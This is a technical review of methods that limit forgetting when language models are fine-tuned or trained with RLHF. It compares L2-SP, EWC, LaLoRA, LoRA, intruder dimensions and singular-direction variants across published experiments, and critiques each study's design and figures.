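|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 (rooms) | 79.6% | 84.2% | −24.1 | −5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 (breeds) | 81.4% | 85.1% | −14.1 | −4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | −15.4 | −4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | −16.9 | −3.6 |

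The changes are in percentage points. L2-SP prevented between two thirds and four fifths of the forgetting and also improved accuracy on the new task. It beat freezing the network's first layers and added less than 1% to the computation in each training step.

RLHF is unlikely to offer such a gain without a trade-off. The new datasets had at most 100 training images per class, so an unconstrained network would over-fit, and staying near the starting weights prevented some of that. The gain in accuracy was smallest on the larger version of Caltech 256, which fits this explanation. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of L2-SP, because the alternative was weight decay rather than training without any penalty. Some of the forgetting in the weight-decay columns may come from weight decay pulling the weights toward zero.

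The benefit also depends on how well the starting weights suit the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed the improvement on Caltech but found that L2-SP did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet.

Li and colleagues' appendix helps to explain how the penalty can reduce forgetting without cancelling what the model learns. They approximate the new task's loss as a bowl whose steepness, or curvature, differs by direction. If the curvature in some direction is h, the model with L2-SP travels a fraction

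h / (h + λ)

of the way from the starting point to the new task's optimum. With λ at 0.35, a direction with curvature 10 keeps 97% of its movement, and one with curvature 0.1 keeps 22%. The penalty mostly cancels movement that the new task hardly needs. If much of the drift during RLHF is of this kind, the penalty can remove it at little cost in reward.

Early stopping has a similar effect. Under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η, the fraction travelled after T steps is 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ, which is also smallest where h is small. But this fraction approaches 1 as training continues, whereas the penalty keeps it below 1 however long training runs.

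L1 did worse in the same study, and on one task it was even less accurate than weight decay. Li and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser. The L1 pull reverses abruptly at each weight's starting value, so ordinary gradient steps tend to overshoot. A method designed for such penalties gave poor results, so they settled on a smoothed version of L1 that was still somewhat unstable. A real training run may therefore only come close to the exact zeros in the three-weight example, which come from the ideal solution.

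### The main objection: not all weights matter equally

L2-SP charges the same price for moving any weight by a given amount, although some weights matter far more to old abilities than others. Let Δ be the change in the weights. For small changes, the loss on an old task rises by about

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the slope of the old task's loss at θ0 and H is the matrix of its curvatures. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that if the starting model already does the old task about as well as it can, the slope is close to zero and the curvature term dominates. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, and moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.00005. L2-SP charges 0.005λ for either.

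This is the curvature of the new task's loss, not the h in the previous formula. L2-SP allows more movement in directions where this curvature is high, regardless of the effect on the old task. If a direction matters greatly to both reward and translation, L2-SP lets the model move along it, and translation suffers.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each weight its own price. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) writes its loss as

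ℓ_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ0ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the old data. To compute it, one runs the starting model on old inputs, takes the slope of each possible output's log-probability with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over inputs and outputs. A large Fᵢ means a small change in the weight changes the model's predictions a lot. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives L2-SP.

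EWC keeps one number per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights. Storing the interactions too would take a matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a 7-billion-parameter model. For most people, the larger obstacle is that EWC needs the old data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) left EWC out of its comparison of ways to prevent forgetting without replay for this reason.

Giving each weight its own penalty strength helps more in some experiments than in others. Li and colleagues tested L2-SP with Fisher weights computed from the real ImageNet and Places data. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with plain L2-SP, and accuracy on the old tasks dropped by 0.4 to 0.6 points less. That improvement is small compared with the 9 to 19 points that separated plain L2-SP from weight decay. However, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) trained a model on a series of tasks and found that Fisher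 weighting did significantly better than penalizing all weights equally.

*Fishers for Free?* also found that the running average of each weight's squared gradient, which Adam already keeps, worked in place of the Fisher information. Someone who has downloaded a model would need the average from pre-training, though, because the average from the RLHF run measures which weights matter to reward. Developers seldom publish the pre-training average.

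### LaLoRA: estimating curvature from a few public examples

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) try using public benchmarks in place of the missing pre-training data. Their method, LaLoRA, combines an EWC-style penalty with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains two small matrices, A and B, for each chosen weight matrix, adding their product BA to it. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product initially changes nothing.

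Before fine-tuning, LaLoRA estimates a curvature for each entry of A and B. It does this by running the model on surrogate data, which stand in for the pre-training text, and averaging the squared slopes of the log-probability of the correct answers. (The "La" stands for Laplace approximation, which describes the region around a trained model by its curvature.) During fine-tuning, LaLoRA adds the EWC penalty on the entries' distance from their initial values to the loss, and the penalty is stronger for entries with higher estimated curvature.

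The surrogate data came from WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, three tests of common sense and science knowledge. One batch of four examples from each, twelve in total, was enough. Estimating the curvature took under a second per dataset, and the penalty added less than 1% to the time of each training step. More elaborate estimates, which include some interactions between weights, did no better.

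Sliwa and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K's maths problems and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on the same three benchmarks. With LoRA alone, the model finished at 60.9% on the benchmarks and 24.8% on maths. With LaLoRA at λ = 1,000, it finished at 64.9% and 24.0%. That is a gain of four percentage points in retained knowledge, for a loss in maths that is within the variation between runs. (The paper's text gives 65.9% as the main result, but that figure belongs to λ = 1,000,000, where the maths score fell to 22.3%.)

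They also tested a plain L2 penalty on the LoRA weights, which is the same method with equal penalty strength for every weight. For each penalty, the table shows the run with the highest maths score among those within half a point of that penalty's best benchmark average. Each cell gives the benchmark average, then the maths score.

| Model and training data | LoRA alone | Plain L2 | LaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
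| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 60.9 / 24.8 | 65.7 / 19.1 | 65.7 / 24.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH (harder problems) | 58.8 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 7.6 | 65.9 / 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 61.6 / 34.9 | 70.0 / 37.6 | 70.6 / 40.9 |

Both penalties retain nearly the same amount, so most of the protection comes from having a penalty at all. Under a strong penalty, using the estimated curvature mainly affects how much maths the model learns. It adds almost six points on GSM8K for the smaller model and about three for the larger one. On MATH it gives no advantage at this level of retention, though with a weaker penalty LaLoRA reached a higher maths score than plain L2. The MATH scores are all below 10%, and with three runs per setting, differences of a point or two mean little.

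The reason for LaLoRA's advantage on GSM8K is less clear than it looks, because LaLoRA penalises changes only to B and leaves A free. B starts at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the model's output. The estimated curvature of every entry in A is therefore zero, and so is its penalty. The paper reports 2,752,512 weights with zero curvature, which is the number of entries in A (two 16 × 3,072 matrices in each of the model's 28 layers).

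The weight changes show the same split. With LaLoRA, the entries of A moved slightly more than in ordinary LoRA. The tenth of all weights with the highest curvature, all of them in B, moved about a hundredth as far as in ordinary LoRA, and the rest of B moved about a twentieth as far. The plain L2 penalty also held A near its random initial values, which protects no old ability and may hinder learning. So some of LaLoRA's advantage over plain L2 may come from leaving A free to move, not from knowing which entries of B matter. Testing a plain L2 penalty on B alone would have separated these effects, but Sliwa and colleagues don't report that test.

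The choice of surrogate data also raises a question, because the same benchmarks were used to estimate the curvature and to measure forgetting. Sliwa and colleagues checked this in part by estimating the curvature from a single benchmark. WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three, though using all three worked best. But these are all English multiple-choice tests of similar knowledge, and a dozen such examples may not show which weights matter for French or for refusing harmful requests. In the long run, Sliwa and colleagues suggest, developers could publish curvature estimates with the weights so that users can apply the method without the original text.

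### Other recent tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 tested penalties toward the start in language models without LoRA, and both found a real but limited benefit. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on 8,000 factual questions, half with answers it already knew and half with answers new to it. It then compared the model's scores on the new facts and on known facts held out of training:

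| Method | Known facts held out | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| L2 toward the start | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

The L2 penalty toward the starting weights kept about three points more of the old knowledge without reducing learning of new facts. EWC, with the Fisher information estimated from a sample of known facts, kept nearly two more. Self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs rather than its weights, did far better than either. The comparison may be a little unfair to L2, since its λ was set to match the size of self-distillation's gradients, and a stronger penalty might have retained more. Weight decay did not harm old knowledge here, unlike in the image network, but it was the only method in the table that clearly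 held back learning of the new facts.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) trained a Qwen model on 40 million tokens of Korean. An L2 penalty toward the original weights reduced forgetting by 64.3% and learning by 15.4%. A constant low learning rate reduced learning by 53.8%. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model prevented nearly all forgetting but also at least 95% of the learning. This reverses the order in the factual-question test, where restraining outputs worked best, probably because learning Korean requires large changes in the model's predictions on Korean text.

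*A Deafening Silence* attributes the drawback of L2 to its equal treatment of all weights. Much of the forgetting in this experiment came from the output embeddings (the weights that set each token's score) of tokens that rarely appear in the Korean text. These embeddings could have stayed unchanged without hindering the new task, but L2 restrained the weights that the model needed for Korean just as strongly.

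## How does LoRA limit what training can change?

A penalty on weight change lets training move every weight but discourages moving far from the starting values. LoRA instead restricts the form of the update, which rules out most changes before training begins, and does not penalize distance. It was designed to save memory and computation. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and the GPU memory by a factor of three. Researchers took an interest in its effect on forgetting later.

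### The update and where it starts

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For each matrix W that the engineer chooses to adapt, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

in its place. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is usually a small number such as 8 or 16, and α is a constant that scales the update. Training changes A and B and leaves W alone.

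Because B starts at zero, W′ equals W at first and training begins exactly at θ0. If B started with random values, as A does, the model would begin as a randomly disturbed version of θ0. If both matrices started at zero, training would never move, because the gradient for each matrix is a product that includes the other. With only B at zero, the first step changes B and leaves A as it was. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, where G is the gradient for the whole matrix, this step changes W by

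−η(α/r)² G AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change the weight matrix by −ηG. LoRA multiplies this update by AᵀA, which keeps only the part of the gradient G that lies along the rows of A, so at first the model can learn only in r randomly chosen directions. Later steps also turn the rows of A toward directions that suit the new task.

For an m × n matrix, LoRA of rank r trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. At those sizes, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for a square matrix, while the full matrix has 16,777,216, which is 256 times as many. LoRA's count grows in proportion to the rank, so it reaches an eighth of the full matrix's count at rank 256 and equals it at rank 2,048.

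After training, an engineer can merge the adapter (the trained A and B) by adding the update to W, so the model runs no slower than before. If the engineer doesn't merge it, removing the adapter restores θ0 exactly.

### Limiting directions without limiting size

Write aᵢ for the rows of A and bᵢ for the columns of B. For an input x, the update adds

(α/r) Σ (aᵢ · x) bᵢ

to the matrix's output. The product aᵢ · x measures how much of the input lies along aᵢ, and the update adds a matching amount of bᵢ. At rank 8 there are eight such pairs. An input at right angles to all eight aᵢ produces the same output as before, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions that leaves 4,088 independent directions untouched. Few real inputs lie entirely within those directions, however, so the update affects most of them to some degree.

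The formula does not limit the length of aᵢ or bᵢ, so a low-rank change can still be large. Consider two changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The first adds 0.01 along each of 4,096 independent directions, for full rank and an L2 size of 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. The second adds 10 along one direction, for a rank of one and an L2 size of 10. LoRA at rank 8 can make the second change but not the first. A squared L2 penalty would be about 244 times as large for the second.

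A low-rank update can therefore be large and do a lot of damage. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified attention model with a low-rank change to its weights. The results suggest that the model switches fairly abruptly from remembering to forgetting as the change grows. Real models also forget under LoRA. Kalajdzievski used it in the runs that halved Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests, and Sliwa and colleagues developed LaLoRA because models trained with LoRA alone lost old knowledge.

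### Does LoRA forget less for the same amount of learning?

The main measurements come from supervised training, mostly on code, maths, classification or specialist text, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment training.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and, separately, on maths. For each subject they used both up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and a set of questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for maths). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They searched for a good learning rate for each method and set α to twice the rank.

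HumanEval and GSM8K measured the new skill. The average accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande measured how much old ability remained. Each cell below gives the new skill, then the old-ability average, in per cent:

| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 / 63.5 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 26.3 / 54.5 |
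| Maths web pages, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 / 63.7 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 29.3 / 61.8 |
| Coding questions, 4 passes | 35.8 / 65.2 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 47.0 / 51.2 |
| Maths questions, 4 passes | 58.0 / 61.6 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

In every row, a higher rank led to more learning and more forgetting. Rank therefore adjusts the balance between alignment and forgetting, much like the number of training steps or the strength of a penalty.

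But any method that changes the model less, including a shorter run, will usually learn less and forget less. Biderman and colleagues therefore also compared old abilities at similar levels of new skill, and found that LoRA's advantage depended on the training data. On coding questions, full fine-tuning needed eight passes through the data to reach 49.7% on HumanEval, and by then its average score on old abilities had fallen to 44.6%. LoRA at rank 256 reached the same skill in four passes and still averaged 63.1% on old abilities. On raw code, the advantage was much smaller. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, with 59.9% on old abilities, while LoRA at rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to reach 22.4%, with 61.7% on old abilities.

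Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off on maths. When trained on maths web pages, it scored nine points higher than LoRA at rank 256 and kept just as much of the model's old abilities. When trained on maths questions, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K and 59.9% on the old abilities after two passes over the data. LoRA at rank 256 took four passes to reach 62.5% on GSM8K, with the same 59.9% on the old abilities. One likely reason is that the maths data resembles the pre-training text more closely. The maths web pages are almost entirely in English and caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, so there was less forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

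The closest test to alignment training used Tülu-v2-mix, a set of about 326,000 examples that includes conversations with an assistant as well as maths and code. LoRA at rank 16 matched full fine-tuning in conversation quality, as judged by GPT-4 on 80 questions. Forgetting was mild for every method. After two passes through the data, full fine-tuning had the highest average score on old abilities, 66.0% against about 65% for LoRA. After six passes it had the lowest, 62.1% against 65.7% for rank 16. Stopping full fine-tuning after two passes would therefore have made LoRA unnecessary for preventing forgetting.

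The same paper reports that models trained with LoRA forgot less than models trained with weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). However, weight decay doesn't penalize distance from the starting weights, so this doesn't show that LoRA beats a penalty that does. LoRA also kept more variety in the model's solutions to coding problems.

Some of LoRA's protection may come from the weights it leaves unchanged. Biderman and colleagues note that standard LoRA often doesn't train the embeddings. In the Korean experiment, much of the forgetting came from changes to the output embeddings, which such a LoRA run would not have changed at any rank.

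LoRA may learn less because the changes that full fine-tuning makes are not low-rank. Biderman and colleagues found that, for training on raw code, capturing 90% of the variance in these changes took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA usually uses. The new skill may not need all of that rank, though. Adding small random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, and LoRA at rank 256 learned the coding questions as well as full fine-tuning did.

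### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, looked for the source of LoRA's forgetting in the weight matrices themselves. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The directions uᵢ and vᵢ are called singular vectors, and σᵢ is the singular value. The pieces with the largest singular values have the greatest effect on the output.

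An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones. To count them, Shuttleworth and colleagues:

1. decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning;
2. took the ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values;
3. computed the cosine similarity of each with every original singular vector (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle);
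4. counted a vector as an intruder if its highest similarity was below a chosen threshold;
5. added up the counts over all matrices.

A vector can resemble none of the original vectors, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of thousands of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original vectors has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

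Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B after LoRA training at ranks up to 256. They hardly ever found any after full fine-tuning, even with generous thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA training on maths at rank 2,048 produced none, so the low rank seems to be part of the cause. They also give a simple example of how an intruder can arise when training limits the directions of a change but not its size. Adding a random rank-one matrix larger than W's biggest singular value should make the random direction one of the most influential in the new matrix.

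Models with more intruders tended to forget more. The team trained RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, at rank 8 with a range of learning rates, and measured forgetting as the loss on a sample of its pre-training text. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa-base and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model. At the highest learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Setting α to 8 instead of twice the rank also increased both intruders and forgetting, with similar accuracy on the new tasks.

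To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the team took the most influential intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor below 1, without further training. The table gives changes relative to the unaltered LoRA model:

| Model and new task | Rank | Factor | New-task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
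| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Shrinking an original singular vector of similar size made forgetting worse, so the benefit depends on which part of the matrix is shrunk. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting. The abstract makes the stronger claim that forgetting is "vastly localized" to them, but the largest reduction in these tests was 52%. The other intruders in each matrix may account for more of the forgetting. Shrinking intruders can also have a downside, as the maths result at rank 16 shows.

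Someone without pre-training data can use this procedure because it requires only the weights from before and after training. They can also count intruders to choose between two models that do equally well on the new task, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend.

### Repeated rounds of training

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each round of LoRA training added new intruder dimensions. LoRA may therefore protect a model during one round of training but do worse than full fine-tuning over several.

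Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reports nearly the opposite. He trained BERT-base, another small text classifier, on four language tasks in sequence, with LoRA at rank 8. He measured forgetting as the drop from a task's accuracy just after training on it to its accuracy at the end. EWC, the Fisher-weighted penalty, served as a further baseline:

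| Method | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9% | 64.5% |
| LoRA | 0.6% | 59.5% |
| Best EWC setting | 15.5% | 67.0% |

Pandey ran EWC separately with different random seeds, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others. LoRA has by far the least forgetting and the lowest final accuracy. Adding the forgotten accuracy back to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after training on each task, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning but only about 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks, so the LoRA models may have learned very little to forget.

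The learning rate is a likely cause. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. With six tasks instead of four, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but accuracy on one task, recognising paraphrases, fell by about 36 points. Accuracy would fall about as much if a model switched from always giving the more common answer on that task to always giving the other.

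Pandey attributes the protection more to freezing most of the network than to low rank. In a further test, training only the final classification layer led to 3.1% forgetting, close to LoRA's 2.6%. This fits the idea that a model keeps its abilities if almost nothing in it can change, but such a model may be unable to learn much.

A different experiment avoids the problem of a model that learned nothing. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to eight kinds of text in turn. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. After training with rank-one LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, perplexity on the seven earlier kinds of text was 17.9% higher on average than in the original model.

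A lower learning rate of 0.0003 reduced this but didn't prevent it. The paper gives 10.2% in its text, though the final row of its results averages 9.3%. At this rate, one round of training on medical abstracts hardly affected the model's performance on other text, so the harm built up over successive rounds. Perplexity on the medical text was 5.6% below the original model's after the medical round and 15.9% above it after all eight rounds.

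Rank made little difference. In runs with another order of texts and the higher learning rate, the model ended up 12.2% worse on earlier text at rank 1, 11.7% worse at rank 8 and 13.3% worse at rank 16. When LoRA was applied to four attention matrices per layer instead of one, the model ended up 27.4% worse at rank 16. The number of matrices that LoRA changes may therefore matter more than the rank within each.

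Yao and colleagues ran these tests to promote their method, GAIN, which rescales the existing weights instead of adding new ones. The extended version of GAIN improved perplexity on earlier text by 12.9%. They report that LoRA also did badly on four larger models, but they used the 0.001 learning rate for all of them. In a separate test on Llama-2-70B, that rate raised perplexity by 17.5% even on the text the model was training on. This suggests the rate was poorly chosen, so the cautious run on GPT-2 Large is better evidence about LoRA.

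Their explanation, that LoRA adds output directions the original matrix cannot produce, can't be right for a matrix whose outputs already span the whole space. Their measurements fit a weaker explanation, close to that of Shuttleworth and colleagues, that LoRA changes which directions are most influential. After the eight rounds, the ten most influential directions in the LoRA model overlapped with the original ten by only 0.53, compared with 0.91 for the extended version of GAIN.

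### When the protection disappears

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, September 2026) gives a condition under which LoRA should help. It analyses a small network that learns one task by ordinary training and a second through LoRA. The network is simple enough for equations to predict its error on both tasks throughout training.

LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning if the second task begins before the network has specialised, meaning that individual hidden units have come to represent individual features of the first task. If the second task begins after specialisation, LoRA reuses those units and forgets as much as full fine-tuning does.

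Unlike Pandey, Marchetta and colleagues compare forgetting at the point where each method first reaches a given performance on the second task, so a method can't appear safe just because it has learned little. Before specialisation, forgetting also rose with rank, and it kept rising after performance on the second task stopped improving at about rank five, the number of features in that task.

It is unclear which case applies to a pre-trained language model, which might have specialised for some abilities and not for others. Marchetta and colleagues argue that the earlier stage is realistic, because people usually stop training once performance is good enough, before the network has fully specialised. They tested the theory's ranking of methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, where LoRA again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but they warn against applying the theory's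 numbers to large networks.

Their main criticism of LoRA is that rank does not determine which directions training will use. In the photograph experiment, the share of the update that fell on the parts of the network most important to the first task was no lower than chance at any rank. Freezing the most important hidden units and adapting the others reduced forgetting both before and after specialisation. They found those units using their network's separate output layer for the first task. A language model has one output layer for all tasks, so researchers would need another way to find the parts that matter to translation or arithmetic.

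### Choosing the singular directions

An engineer can choose directions using only the original weights by taking the singular value decomposition of W. The engineer initializes BA to some of the decomposition's components, instead of starting B at zero, and subtracts those components from the frozen weights so that the sum is still W and training still starts at θ0. PiSSA uses the components with the largest singular values, and MiLoRA uses those with the smallest.

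*Least but not Last* (2026) also tried the pieces in between. On one of its benchmarks the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on new tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 92.9 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 93.0 | 6.6 |
| Largest pieces (PiSSA) | 93.3 | 4.6 |
| Starting 4% of the way down | 93.4 | 2.7 |
| Starting 33% of the way down | 93.7 | 2.2 |
| Starting 66% of the way down | 93.7 | 2.1 |
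| Smallest pieces (MiLoRA) | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement over PiSSA comes from not training the very largest pieces. Starting 4% of the way down the list removes about two fifths of PiSSA's forgetting. Training the middle pieces gives slightly higher accuracy than training the smallest ones, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

Ordinary LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning on this benchmark. On another benchmark in the same paper, it caused far less forgetting (0.4 against 2.7) and was more accurate on the new tasks (90.1% against 87.6%).

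## What does LoRA keep and lose in reinforcement learning and safety training?

LoRA's results in supervised training may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own responses. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, and although several studies show that LoRA can gain about as much reward as full fine-tuning, few of them also test whether the model keeps its earlier abilities. LoRA has also done well in safety training of reasoning models, but those experiments used supervised training.

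### LoRA under PPO

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained Meta's LLaMA 7B with PPO on two A100 GPUs, where full fine-tuning would have needed eight. They took a supervised model and a reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for studying RLHF, and ran only the PPO step, on 20,000 instructions. They used LoRA at rank 8 only on the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. They froze the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. They compared the result with a model that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained with PPO and full fine-tuning.

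The measure of alignment was a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which a group of language models, standing in for human judges, preferred the tested model's response to one from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. To test factual accuracy, some of the tested models were also asked for biographies of 183 people. An automatic test called FActScore split each biography into single claims and measured the share that were correct.

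| Model | Win rate | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| LoRA, same KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
| LoRA, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

(The Jensen-Shannon penalty compares the probabilities of both the current and the starting model with the average of the two.)

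On this one ability, the alignment tax was 5.2 points with full fine-tuning and 0.3 points with LoRA under the same penalty. The win rates were about equal. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a sampling uncertainty of nearly two points, so the table doesn't show that LoRA aligned the model better.

Length probably explains only a small part of the difference in accuracy. After PPO, every model wrote longer biographies, which have to include more obscure facts that are easier to get wrong. But LoRA without a penalty made almost as many claims as the fully tuned model and lost only 1.3 points.

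The comparison has a serious weakness, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't afford to run full fine-tuning, so they compared their models with a single checkpoint from another team. They matched the penalty and batch size, but their LoRA models trained for 100 steps and the released model had trained for the equivalent of 40. The extra steps may have raised LoRA's win rate by giving it more time to gain reward. They also gave it more time to forget, so they are unlikely to explain its better factual accuracy, though a difference in some other setting could. The experiment provides no evidence about translation, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

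### Can LoRA replace the KL penalty?

Removing the KL penalty did not lower LoRA's win rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA already restrains the model because it leaves most of the weights frozen. But the restraint was limited, since by step 180 the KL divergence from the starting model was about six times as large without the penalty as with the standard one.

Across their runs, the win rate rose sharply as KL divergence increased, peaked between about 0.05 and 0.12 per token, and then gradually fell. This is the same pattern of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found, so LoRA doesn't remove the need to stop in time. Factual accuracy in the table was also a point lower without the penalty, though a difference that small may be noise.

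To show that LoRA itself makes the penalty unnecessary, researchers would also have to remove the penalty from full fine-tuning. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on Google's Gemma-3-1B-it. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. They trained the model on GSM8K's school maths problems, rewarding correct answers and the right format.

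After 300 steps, full fine-tuning had reached a reward of 3.0 with the penalty, but its reward had dropped to zero without it. LoRA at rank 16 ended just below 4.0 with or without the penalty. Its KL divergence stayed at about a tenth of full fine-tuning's. The penalty lowered the divergence only modestly for both methods.

Lin and colleagues suggest in an appendix that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full fine-tuning in PPO because full fine-tuning collapses first. If so, part of LoRA's advantage in reinforcement learning is that training stays stable for longer, which is separate from protecting old abilities.

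The training settings may also have contributed to the collapse. Rottman and colleagues used the same settings for every method, but full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA. With a lower rate, it might not have collapsed even without the penalty. They used one random seed and describe their results as preliminary.

They also varied the rank from 4 to 128 on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. KL divergence grew with rank in all three, and at ranks of 64 and above it was about ten times as large as at ranks of 16 and below. To explain this, they analysed a network with a single layer and derived an upper limit on the divergence:

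KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖)

This leaves out small correction terms. Here r is the rank, k is the number of inputs to the layer, A₀ and B₀ are LoRA's two matrices at the start, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training. If the sizes of the matrices and their changes stay the same, raising the rank from 4 to 64 multiplies μ by four. But a larger limit need not mean a larger divergence. The derivation assumes that both matrices start with random values, while LoRA normally starts B at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the derivation only as a qualitative explanation.

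The measured trend may depend on the scale of the update as well as its rank. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, so a higher rank r means a smaller multiplier unless α rises too. Rottman and colleagues do not report their α, which makes it hard to tell how far their result applies to other setups.

We can't tell from their benchmarks whether LoRA protects old abilities. They tested the trained models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but didn't report scores from before training. Many of the scores they do report are also close to the 25% expected from guessing.

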